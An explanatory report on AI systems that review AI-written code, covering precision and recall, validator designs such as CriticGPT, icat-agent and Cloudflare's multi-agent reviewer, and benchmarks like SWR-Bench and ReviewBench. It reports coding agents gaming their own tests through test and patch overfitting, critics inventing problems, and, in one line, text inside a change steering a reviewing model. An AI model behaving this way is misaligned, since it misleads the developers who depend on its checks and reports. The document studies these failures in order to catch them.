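# AI validators for AI-written code: how well they review, how consistent they are, and how to check them

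## The workflow and the terms used to judge it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it is merged into the shared code. Teams do this to catch defects and to keep more than one person familiar with each part of the system. Until recently, people both wrote and reviewed the code. In a generate-and-verify workflow, one AI system, the coding agent, edits the codebase, runs tools and proposes a change. Another, the validator, examines the change before a human reviewer does. If the validator only comments and makes no decisions, developers usually call it an AI reviewer.

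Code changes are normally submitted as pull requests, which are sets of edits that an author submits together, with a description, on a hosting platform such as GitHub. A pull request stays open until somebody merges it into the shared code or closes it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how, while it is open, reviewers comment on particular lines, the author answers and revises, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. The steps are the same when AI writes and reviews the code.

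### One change, from task to merge

A function of a few lines is enough to show each stage. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an early AI critic on a request for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. In the paper, ChatGPT answered this as a one-off question. The workflow in a working repository described here is an illustration built around the same code.

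The coding agent receives the task, reads the surrounding code and writes the function, which converts the path to an absolute one and checks that the resulting text begins with "/safedir". The agent then writes two tests, one checking that a file inside the directory opens and the other that a file in /etc raises an error. Both tests pass, and the agent opens a pull request.

The deterministic checks run next. These are programs, such as a compiler, a type checker or a static analyser (which searches code for known bad patterns without running it), that give the same result every time on the same input. They find nothing here because the syntax is right, the types match, and the team's analyser has no rule against this pattern.

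The function is still unsafe. It opens /safedir_old/passwords.txt, which is in a different directory, because that path also begins with "/safedir". It also never checks where a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points somewhere else) ends, so a link inside /safedir can lead anywhere on the machine. The validator reads the change to find such problems. It then reports findings, each of which is one specific problem, gives a verdict of approve or reject on the whole change, or does both.

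If the validator rejects the change, its findings go back to the coding agent for repair, and the new version goes through the checks and the validator again. This second pass matters even when the first finding was correct, because the repair may be incomplete. The critic in the 2024 demonstration identified both holes and recommended a Python function called commonpath "or a more robust method". That function compares whole directory names, so it blocks /safedir_old, but it doesn't protect against links unless the code resolves them first. An agent that only applied the named suggestion would leave one hole open, and its change would probably still pass all its tests.

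Last, a human reads the change, with whatever the validator wrote about it, and decides whether to merge.

### Scoring the validator

Suppose that the validator reports three findings on the first version: the directory-name hole, a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, and a complaint that its error message reveals too much. (The 2024 critic made comments of all three kinds on this function, and McAleese and colleagues judged that it overstated the severity of everything but the vulnerability.) Suppose also that an expert accepts only the first as a real problem, and that the reference set, the list of known problems against which the team scores a reviewer, holds the two holes described above. Two fractions then describe the review:

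precision = real problems reported ÷ all findings reported = 1/3

recall = real problems reported ÷ all real problems present = 1/2

Low precision wastes the time of the people who check the findings, and they eventually stop checking. Low recall lets defects through. Improving one tends to worsen the other. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the bug in question, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. They built a search procedure that could adjust the number of claims to trade precision against recall, but they did not know which balance was best for their purpose.

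A validator's verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false approval lets a defective change through. Approving the first version of the function would be a false approval, and it can end with a stranger reading the password file. A false rejection turns down a sound change. Suppose the agent fixes both holes properly, but the validator still rejects the change because the function opens files only for reading, which is all the task asked for. That false rejection leads to another round of repair, which can damage code that was fine.

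A validator can score well on verdicts and badly on findings, or the reverse. If it rejects the first version solely because of the read-only complaint, its verdict is right but its recall is zero, and the coding agent will then fix the wrong thing. The accuracy of a validator's verdicts and the usefulness of its comments therefore can't reliably be inferred from each other.

### Why teams added a second agent

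Coding agents produce code faster than people can read it. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by the middle of 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version of a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, but resolved work items rose by only 13.7%, an estimate the economists call borderline. They also estimate that firms put 43.4% more of their labour into review and 22.7% less into coding.

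Vendors report larger numbers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that Faros AI, which sells developer analytics, found a 441.5% increase in median time in review. However, Faros was comparing each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. The Harvard estimate has not yet been peer-reviewed, but it is the safer one to plan with.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes extra code a poor substitute for human attention. A value near zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard production function with that elasticity, and with the two inputs weighted equally for illustration, doubling AI effort while human effort stays fixed raises output by about 21%, and no amount of AI effort raises it by more than about 26%. Under these assumptions,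 reducing the human effort each change requires, which is the validator's purpose, raises output much more than generating more code does.

AI review has spread quickly. By March 2026, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Usage had grown tenfold since the launch in April 2025, and more than 12,000 organisations ran the reviewer automatically on every pull request. In August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent, so GitHub's AI can now both write a change and review it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations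 rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

An earlier version of the Harvard paper, with data to March 2026, found that 80% of firms used some AI review but that agents wrote only 23% of review comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). Some agent code still gets no review at all. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories that merged all their agent pull requests unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. But in projects that did merge changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged that way, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. The automated stage of the workflow runs these tests, so a weak test that nobody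 read will keep passing defective changes.

In a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company, Newman and colleagues found no evidence that AI review helps reviewers keep up with their work. AI review was common: 93% of respondents had seen an AI bot comment on pull requests they review, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. None of the survey's four measures of use or exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and personal use was associated with slightly more. This doesn't show that AI use causes the difficulty, since overloaded reviewers have the most reason to use a tool. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But 89% of those asked how they handle AI comments said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant. Checking every comment adds to the reading, so a validator saves time only to the extent that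 it lets people safely skip something else.

### From CriticGPT to reviewers that run code

The critic in the /safedir demonstration was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI presented in June 2024. For most code, nobody has a full list of the defects, so nobody can tell whether a critique missed one. McAleese and colleagues therefore planted bugs to train the critic. Contractors inserted a subtle mistake into Python answers written by ChatGPT and wrote the comment that a good reviewer would have left. They were also instructed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and optimised CriticGPT against it. On planted bugs held back for testing, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT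 caught far more than human contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example. On natural errors in ChatGPT's output, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. This second test was easier than it sounds, because it included only errors that a person had already caught. CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than people did. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing an invented problem. When contractors edited the model's critiques, the rate of invented problems fell. In another experiment, contractors had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code, and an early version of the critic did not significantly help them.

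CriticGPT was given only a question and a short answer, and could not look for other files. Reviewing a pull request can require more context. Whether the /safedir function is acceptable may depend on what calls it, or on whether the repository already has a tested routine for the same job. During 2025 and 2026, developers therefore built reviewers that explore the repository themselves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use and contrasts it with OpenAI's deployed reviewer, which can access the whole repository and execute code. GitHub rebuilt Copilot's reviewer similarly. It now plans how to work through a long pull request, retrieves related code, and reads linked issues to see what the change was meant to do. GitHub attributes an initial 8.1% increase in positive feedback to the redesign,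 though this measures whether developers liked the comments, not how many defects the reviewer missed. A reviewer with a sandbox can also demonstrate a defect by creating /safedir_old, calling the function and showing that the file opens, whereas CriticGPT could only assert that a similarly named directory would defeat the check.

An agent that explores and experiments is still a language model selecting what to examine. It can miss a defect or report one that doesn't exist, and it can approve a pull request in one run and reject the same unchanged request in the next. People rely on a compiler because it applies fixed rules the same way every time, and on a colleague because they know her record and can ask her to answer for her decisions. A validator provides neither assurance, so what evidence would justify relying on its verdict, and for which changes?

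## Designing the validator: what it reads, runs and reports

A validator's verdict depends first on what it can read and whether it can run code. Some design choices lead it to miss defects, and others lead it to raise false alarms.

### The change alone or the whole repository

The simplest design gives the model a diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. Most earlier attempts at AI review worked this way, according to Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's reviewer. This design gives the fastest reviews but often misses how a change interacts with the rest of the codebase. The diff that adds the /safedir function is enough to reveal the directory-name hole, because the faulty comparison is in the new lines, but it doesn't show whether the calling code has already resolved symbolic links. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to ignore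 the links or guess about them, and wrong guesses cause false alarms.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) compares several reviewers on recent commits (saved sets of edits) from popular open-source repositories. Experienced software engineers rated each comment for correctness and importance. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, made many high-impact comments when it had only the diff and a default prompt, but it also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, even though those two goals usually conflict. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for software work, including code review, made comments that were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

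OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison can't separate their benefits. The engineers rated only the comments that the reviewers made, so a defect that every reviewer missed didn't count against any of them. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a reviewer that can look something up has less need to guess.

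Exploring a repository uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. To see how many a reviewer needs, Trębacz and colleagues ran GPT-5.1-Codex with larger and smaller token budgets on code from OpenAI's codebase, where an earlier model had found issues that people then confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious issues even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, and a bigger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. A team that sets the budget by testing its validator on human code may therefore set it too low for agents' code. The test set contained only known issues, so the experiment couldn't credit the reviewer for finding new ones.

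Some validators read more than code. Sentry sells software that records errors in running applications, and its reviewer can consult those records. Guidini, Dubey and Shin explain in *Building a Code Review system that uses prod data to predict bugs* that the reviewer also reads the pull request's description and commit messages, searches the web, and keeps "memories", notes about a repository that it updates with each pull request.

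One of these notes affected a review of Sentry's own code. The pull request changed the way the program records analytics events. According to the note, such calls should sit inside an error handler when they are in critical request paths, so that a failure in analytics can't break a user's request. Most of the changed calls had no handler, and the reviewing agent listed seven places as a potential bug. A second agent found that the codebase follows this rule inconsistently. The concern was reasonable, and the diff alone would not have prompted it. But the pull request hadn't removed any handlers, so it introduced a defect only if the new calls could fail in ways the old ones couldn't. A departure from a noted convention is a reason to investigate, but a validator that treats every departure as a bug will produce false alarms.

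Even the whole repository is only part of a system. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains that the company's AI reviewers can flag a change to an API contract, the agreed form in which programs exchange requests, but can't verify that every program relying on it has changed too. They also lack the reasons behind earlier design decisions, so they struggle to judge whether a change moves the architecture in the right direction. Text inside a change can also influence a model that reads it, so a team should treat everything the validator reads as untrusted.

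### Reading the code or running it

Running code can settle whether a suspected failure happens, but a test with a weak or wrong expectation can pass faulty code. In the /safedir example, the coding agent wrote both the function and the two tests that it passed. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this arrangement fails. In test overfitting, an agent writes a weak test and then a patch that satisfies the test without fixing the fault. In patch overfitting, the agent writes the patch first and then a test that confirms whatever the patch does. In the paper's example of patch overfitting, from the Python web framework Django, an agent's wrong patch changed the form of a database query, and its test checked for the new form instead of what the query returned.

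The icat-agent system repairs reported bugs using separate agents for editing and testing, the Patch Editor and the Validator. If the bug report is vague, a third agent first explores the repository and gives both the same summary of the relevant code. The Validator then writes reproduction tests, meant to trigger the reported bug, before it communicates with the Patch Editor. It runs them on the unrepaired code and refines them until at least one fails, because a test that passes while the bug is still there has not reproduced it.

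When the Patch Editor proposes a patch, the Validator applies it to an isolated copy of the repository and reruns the reproduction tests. It also runs regression tests, which are existing tests from the repository that check whether other behaviour still works. It selects those that cover related code and runs them before and after the patch to tell new failures from old ones. The Patch Editor is told whether the original failure remains and whether new ones have appeared, but it has no access to the test code or assertions, so it can't write a patch to fit them. The Validator doesn't receive the Patch Editor's reasoning.

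This separation causes a problem when the test is wrong, because the Patch Editor can't see the mistake and point it out. The Validator therefore rechecks its tests when the same failure keeps recurring. In one case, its test had overwritten a whole block of configuration, discarding a default value, and the Validator corrected the test instead of continuing to reject the patch. Its instructions are to make tests more thorough and never to weaken them so that a failing patch can pass.

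Chen and colleagues tested icat-agent on two benchmarks of real software issues, SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) and SWE-bench Pro (731 issues). The reproduction tests always failed on the original code, as the design requires, and passed on the final patch in 74.6–80.5% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 74.8–78.3% on SWE-bench Pro. In the other cases, either the test or the patch could have been at fault. The final patch was the one the Validator accepted, which was not necessarily correct, so a wrong patch that passed a weak test would also count as a success.

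To test the value of isolation, Chen and colleagues also built a system with the same three roles as icat-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where a central agent collects the others' results in a shared context. Both systems used GPT-5.4. Icat-agent resolved 67.4% of the SWE-bench Pro issues, and the Claude Code version resolved 61.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain partly to isolation. The whole framework also differed, not just the way the agents communicated, so isolation may account for only part of the difference.

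In one of icat-agent's failures, the Patch Editor correctly fixed a Django bug with a one-line change, and the Validator's tests passed. The Patch Editor then made an unrelated edit that stopped Django from detecting some renamed fields. The Validator's tests didn't expose the new fault because they covered only the behaviour in the bug report. A passing result applies only to the version tested and the behaviour the tests exercised, so even a small later edit needs another check, and possibly different tests.

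Requiring a test to fail first is also less informative for new features than for bugs. Any test that calls a function nobody has written yet will fail, even if the test is bad. For such changes, a validator needs some other reason to trust its tests, such as a clear specification. It also needs a safe place to run unfamiliar code. OpenAI, for example, runs Codex in a sandbox with no network access by default.

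### Dividing the work among agents

Cloudflare first tried putting a diff into a prompt and asking a model to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended error handling for functions that already had it. Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialised AI reviewers on each merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request). They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that coding agents read. Each has its own instructions, can search the codebase, and labels every finding as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

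A coordinator then combines the results. Cloudflare uses its most capable and expensive models for this job, because the coordinator has to judge the specialists' findings. It merges duplicates, removes speculation, false positives and nitpicks, and reads the source code to check uncertain findings. It approves a merge request that has only suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to production. It withdraws any earlier approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the merge if there is any critical finding. A human reviewer can override the block by commenting "break glass".

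In its first month, this system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, many of them more than once. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, the average cost was $1.19, and reviews produced about 1.2 findings each. People used the override on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy", but doesn't report how many findings were real. We can't infer that number from the low override rate, because developers can also dismiss a finding by replying "won't fix".

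The severity labels also need checking, since a single critical finding can block a merge. By Cloudflare's counts, its code quality reviewer labelled 6,460 of 74,898 findings critical (8.6%), although Cloudflare says that its security reviewer has the highest proportion, at 4%. The code quality reviewer produced 87% of the critical findings that Cloudflare attributes to a specialist, so the definition of "critical" in its instructions could affect the number of blocked merges more than the other six reviewers' definitions combined.

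Sentry divides the work by suspected bug instead of by subject. One agent reads the change and drafts an analysis, which the system splits into at most three hypotheses. A separate agent investigates each hypothesis, with access to the code and Sentry's error records, and a final agent collects the ones that weren't rejected. Guidini and colleagues argue that an agent with a single question can investigate it more deeply and judge more accurately whether the bug is real. In the analytics example, the investigating agent only had to determine whether a missing error handler mattered in that code.

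This arrangement improves precision, but no agent will investigate a defect that the drafting agent doesn't suspect. The limit of three hypotheses also restricts recall. If a change contains five separate bugs and each hypothesis covers one, a single run can report at most three of them. Missing the others may be acceptable in exchange for less noise when a tool posts comments, but a validator that approves changes has reason to review again after the author has fixed the first three.

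### What ordinary code should decide

When a pull request changes more than five files, Sentry asks a model to select the ones most likely to contain errors and to drop tests and documentation. In the analytics example, the model kept five of the six files. The later agents can still search the test files for background, but reviewing those files isn't part of their task, so a weak test can go unnoticed.

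Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenCodeReview* that a model may select different files on different runs, so their system, which Alibaba has released as open source, selects files with ordinary code. It removes binary files, unsupported file types, generated code and anything the user has excluded. It then matches each remaining file's path to a rule, a written checklist for that kind of file. A rule for a configuration file might cover the handling of secrets, while a rule for a programming language might cover thread safety. If several rules apply, the order of priority is the user's rule for the current run, the project's rule, the user's general rule and the built-in rule. The same change therefore always produces the same files and checklists.

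Each file then goes to its own agent, which can read code, search the repository and look at the changes to other files, but can comment only on its own file. Ordinary code also limits the agent to reading 500 lines at a time and getting 100 matches per text search, and by default it stops the review of a file after 30 rounds. None of the tools runs the code under review. The model still chooses what to look up and what to report, so its findings can vary between runs even when its assignment is the same. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, cost and speed, but not how much the reviews varied from run to run.

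A fixed rule can also make the same mistake every time. OpenCodeReview skips any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so some of the largest edits get no review. Cloudflare uses ordinary code to decide how many specialists to run. A change of at most ten lines in at most twenty files gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, unless a file's path suggests that it concerns security. These small reviews cost $0.20 on average, compared with $1.68 for a full one. But if someone repaired the /safedir check in five lines, in a file whose path didn't suggest security, no security specialist would look at it. Cloudflare's filters also skip files marked as generated, and it has already had to make an exception for database migrations, which often carry that mark even though they change the structure of a database.

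OpenCodeReview uses a model again, as a "reflector", to filter the comments. The reflector receives the comments and the diff, but none of what the reviewing agent found elsewhere in the repository. It may delete a comment only if the diff contradicts it. For example, if the diff shows the /safedir function converting the path to an absolute one, the reflector would delete a comment claiming that the function never does this. It would keep a comment claiming that a caller passes in unchecked user input, because the evidence would be in another file, which the reviewing agent may have seen.

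The reflector runs on the same language model as the reviewer. Li and colleagues limit the information it receives because a model that re-examines its own work with the same context tends to confirm its earlier conclusions. The reflector can't add or rewrite comments, and the system keeps every comment if it can't interpret the reflector's answer. A faulty reflector is therefore more likely to leave noise in the review than to remove a real finding. OpenCodeReview scored higher overall than the review functions of Claude Code and Codex with the same models, but the comparison tested complete systems, so it doesn't show how much the reflector contributed.

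### Which findings to report

A comment can be true and still not be worth reading. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a finding as:

value = P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is a real problem, and P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct). C_saved is the cost the team avoids by learning of a real problem now. C_verification is the cost of having a person check the finding, which applies whether or not the finding is real. C_false alarm is the further damage from a wrong finding, such as an unnecessary edit or lost trust in the reviewer.

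Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 30. With these invented numbers, four findings have the following values in minutes of an engineer's time:

| Finding | P(correct) | C_saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain ordinary bug | 0.95 | 120 | 114 − 10 − 1.5 = +102.5 |
| Doubtful ordinary bug | 0.20 | 120 | 24 − 10 − 24 = −10 |
| Near-certain spelling mistake in a code comment | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 − 10 − 1.5 = −6.75 |
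| Doubtful security hole | 0.20 | 2,400 | 480 − 10 − 24 = +446 |

The near-certain bug is well worth reporting. The doubtful one would save just as much time if it were real, but it isn't worth the interruption. But confidence alone doesn't decide the matter. The spelling mistake is almost certainly real and still costs more to check than it saves, while the security hole is probably a mistake and should be reported anyway. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth reporting:

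P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) ÷ (C_saved + C_false alarm)

The threshold is 40/150, or about 27%, for the ordinary bug and 40/2,430, or less than 2%, for the security hole. A single confidence threshold for all findings would therefore either report too many minor doubts or hide serious ones. Teams can use the formula as a guide to these trade-offs but can't calculate it exactly, because nobody knows the probabilities in advance and a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

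Designers set the threshold for reporting a finding through instructions. OpenAI chose somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A team can change that balance by telling the validator to report only serious faults that it is sure about, to list everything it suspects, or to aim for a point between the two. The team can also give different repositories different instructions.

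Cloudflare gives each specialist reviewer a list of what not to report, which it considers the most valuable part of the prompt. The security reviewer's list excludes theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions and problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. These exclusions are meant to reduce noise, but they can also hide real defects. To exploit the symbolic-link hole in the /safedir function, someone must first get a link into the directory, and a reviewer might dismiss that as an unlikely precondition. If the system approves every change with no reported findings, it could then wrongly approve this one. A team that relies on verdicts should keep the findings it hides from developers and check whether any of them would have changed the decision.

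The right threshold also depends on who receives the findings. OpenAI uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for those checks to be over-sensitive. No person has to read each alarm, so verification takes almost no effort and nobody loses patience. Checks during training can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intent from an incomplete description, and a person has to deal with its wrong guesses.

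Over-sensitivity also causes problems in training. A model trained against an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would frustrate its users. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task instead of reusing the training-time checker. A validator that sends its findings straight back to a coding agent falls between these two cases. Its false alarms take up no human attention, but the agent may act on them and damage correct code.

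## Measuring a reviewer against known defects

To measure a reviewer's precision and recall, testers collect code changes, list the known problems in each, run the reviewer and match its findings to the list. Most of the difficulty is in making the list, and how testers make it can change a score more than the choice of model does.

### Scoring one change

Suppose a pull request adds the /safedir function and a web page that lets people download files through it. The reference set lists four problems: the directory-name hole, the symbolic-link hole, an internal error report that visitors see when a file is missing, and a test that passes whatever the function does. A reviewer reports six findings. Three match the list, and the reviewer misses the symbolic-link hole. The other three are a complaint that the function opens files only for reading, a request for a longer code comment, and a warning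 that the page loads each whole file into memory, so a very large file could crash the server.

precision = 3/6 = 50%

recall = 3/4 = 75%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 60%

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives one number for ranking reviewers. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a reviewer that finds every problem but is right only 5% of the time gets an F1 below 10%. F1 also treats precision and recall as equally important, which few teams do. The more general score Fβ treats recall as β times as important as precision:

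Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The same review scores 68% with β = 2 and 54% with β = 0.5.

The warning about large files is correct, but it counts as a false alarm, like the read-only complaint, because the problem wasn't on the testers' list. If the testers add it, the same review scores 4/6 (67%) on precision, 4/5 (80%) on recall and 73% on F1. If they then find three more real problems that the reviewer missed, its recall drops to 4/8. An incomplete list therefore makes precision look too low and can make recall look too low or too high. It lowers scores most for reviewers that find problems nobody else noticed.

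### Deciding whether a finding matches

Two people rarely describe a bug in the same words, so testers need a rule for deciding when a finding and a known problem are the same. Many older benchmarks measured how much of a comment's wording overlapped with a human reviewer's. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach by asking three experts to pick the better review in each of 1,000 pairs. It measured how well each scoring method agreed with the experts using Cohen's kappa, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, scored between −35 and −41, so it tended to give higher marks to the review the experts thought was worse. A language model that gave each review a mark out of ten did better, at 31 to 45. Counting how many known problems each review found, and how many false alarms it raised, scored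 53 to 62, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another.

That method still needs a language model to judge whether each finding matches a known problem. Zeng and colleagues compared the matching judgments of people and models on a sample of 100 reviews, and every pair they compared agreed with a kappa between 71 and 87. A model can evidently do this narrow task about as well as a person. These kappas don't measure whether the list of known problems is complete.

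Other benchmarks use stricter rules. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) first uses ordinary code to compare each finding with the known defects by file, line number (within five lines) and type of problem. That settles about 70% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges the rest, with half credit for a partial match. AACR-Bench, which Li and colleagues used for OpenCodeReview, requires a finding to express the same concern at the same place in the code. A reviewer that reports the directory-name hole on the line where the download page calls the function might get credit under Zeng and colleagues' rule, which compares only meaning, but none under a rule that also compares locations.

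### Where the known problems come from

Comments by human reviewers are the most natural source of known defects. Zeng and colleagues collected past pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each discussion and extract the changes that reviewers had asked for. They kept a pull request only if three separate runs of the model agreed. Graduate students then checked a sample, with two students assigned to each pull request, and settled disagreements by discussion. The benchmark has 500 pull requests that needed changes, with an average of 1.9 known problems each, and 500 clean ones, which test whether a reviewer reports problems where there are none.

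Human comments record what one team noticed and cared about. On a change labeled clean, SWR-Bench counts every finding as a false alarm, including any real bug that the human reviewers missed. Only 31.8% of its known problems concern how the software behaves. Most of the others are about structure or maintainability, such as moving code or adding tests. A reviewer told to report only serious bugs, as OpenAI's is, would have low recall on this list even if it did its job perfectly.

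Later fixes reveal some of what the original reviewers missed. The SZZ algorithm traces the lines that a bug fix altered back to the change that introduced them. It sometimes identifies the wrong change, and it can't find bugs that nobody has fixed. Zeng and colleagues used it only as an extra check, to discard pull requests with defects that were found later.

Kumar and colleagues relied on fixes more heavily. They took 50 merged bug-fix pull requests from eight well-known projects and treated every block of code that a fix removed or changed as the location of a bug. But such pull requests often include reformatting and tidying, so the list contains "bugs" that no reviewer should report. They also don't say whether they reversed each fix before showing it to the models, so that the change put the bug back. Otherwise, the models were reviewing new code from which the bug had already been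 removed.

Testers who plant bugs themselves know what each one is and where it is. The code review company Qodo put 580 issues, some of them bugs and others breaches of good practice, into 100 pull requests that real projects had merged. Its own tool came first among eight, with an F1 of 60.1%. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* objects that a language model invented these bugs and that people never wrote or shipped them. DeepSource is a competitor, but the objection is sound, because a model may more easily spot the kind of mistake a model would think of. The merged code may also contain bugs that nobody planted, and reporting one lowers a reviewer's measured precision.

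*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims for more realistic mistakes by having a model write its own version of a change. The differences between that version and the code the project merged become a checklist of points for a reviewer to raise. However, two programmers can solve the same problem in different correct ways, so a difference from the merged code isn't always a defect. The scoring is also lenient about false alarms. In each language, the 450 defective changes carry 90% of the weight and the 50 clean ones, where the correct response is "No comment", carry 10%. A reviewer that covers 60% of the checklists and comments on every clean change scores 54%, almost the same as one that covers 50% and never comments on a clean change (55%). Unnecessary comments on the defective changes don't lower the score.

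Testers can also pool findings from many human and AI reviewers and have experts keep the valid ones. AACR-Bench roughly followed this method, with AI assistance and more than 80 senior engineers checking the results over three rounds. Pooling gives a longer list than human comments alone, but it favours the reviewers that contributed. Suppose one AI reviewer was the only source for 40 of 100 validated findings. If it reports those 40 again when testers score it, its recall is at least 40%, whereas a new reviewer has to find them independently. Real problems that only the new reviewer can find aren't on the list.

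This bias could be large, because AI models often find different issues. The security company Echo had three models, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, audit the same three open-source packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*, 100 of the 121 distinct issues were each reported by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. Many of those issues may not be real. Each model also ran only once, so some of the disagreement could be variation that would appear between runs of the same model. Models also have more room to differ when they audit a whole package than when they review one change. Even so, a pool drawn from two or three models probably misses much of what another model would report.

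### GitHub's ReviewBench

In October 2026, Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) announced *ReviewBench*, GitHub's public benchmark for AI reviewers. (The software company LangChain has a different benchmark with the same name.) Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) describes the benchmark's 219 pull requests, which come from 187 public repositories and cover 19 programming languages. The mix of languages and repository sizes reflects GitHub as a whole, but GitHub deliberately included fewer tiny, single-file changes than developers submit. Scores on ReviewBench therefore don't predict how a reviewer would do on an average day's pull requests.

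To build the reference set, GitHub gathered candidate findings from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, merged those that described the same issue, and judged the results against a common rubric. The set draws on most of the sources above, so it should be more complete than a list from any one of them.

ReviewBench reports precision, recall and F1 in two forms. The grounded metrics count only findings that match the reference set. The augmented metrics also count findings outside the set that an AI judge considers valid. In the download example, precision would rise from 50% to 67% if the judge accepted the warning about large files. GitHub uses grounded recall to compare reviewers and the augmented metrics to assess each reviewer individually. This makes sense because grounded recall measures every reviewer against the same list, while the augmented metrics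 include different extra findings for each reviewer. The augmented figures also depend on the accuracy of the judge, which might accept a plausible but wrong finding.

Grounded recall ignores false alarms, so a reviewer can raise its score just by commenting more. Users can re-rank the leaderboard by Fβ with their own value of β, and a team that plans to show findings to people should do so.

GitHub also has a stake in the outcome, because it uses ReviewBench to develop Copilot's reviewer. If Copilot, or the models behind it, supplied a large share of the candidate findings, Copilot would have the contributor's advantage. A high validation rate for the reference set wouldn't remove that advantage, because the listed problems could be real and the list still incomplete. Users can inspect the test data, and before comparing Copilot with an outside tool, they should check how many reference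 findings came from each source and how many from that source alone.

The publication rule may also inflate scores slightly. A developer tries out a reviewer on 25 pull requests and then runs it three times on the full set. After a reviewer's first entry, ReviewBench publishes a new score only if it beats the old one, so a developer who keeps resubmitting the same reviewer will eventually get a higher published score by luck.

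### What reviewers score

The results on SWR-Bench were poor. The best combination Zeng and colleagues tested, PR-Review running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 16.7% precision and 23.2% recall. It averaged 1.32 findings per change, of which 1.10 were false alarms by the benchmark's rules. Hybrid-Review, which adds a static analyser's output to the prompt, raised 7.6 false alarms per change with DeepSeek-R1 and reached only 28.4% recall. A model given unfiltered static analysis warnings may simply repeat them as findings.

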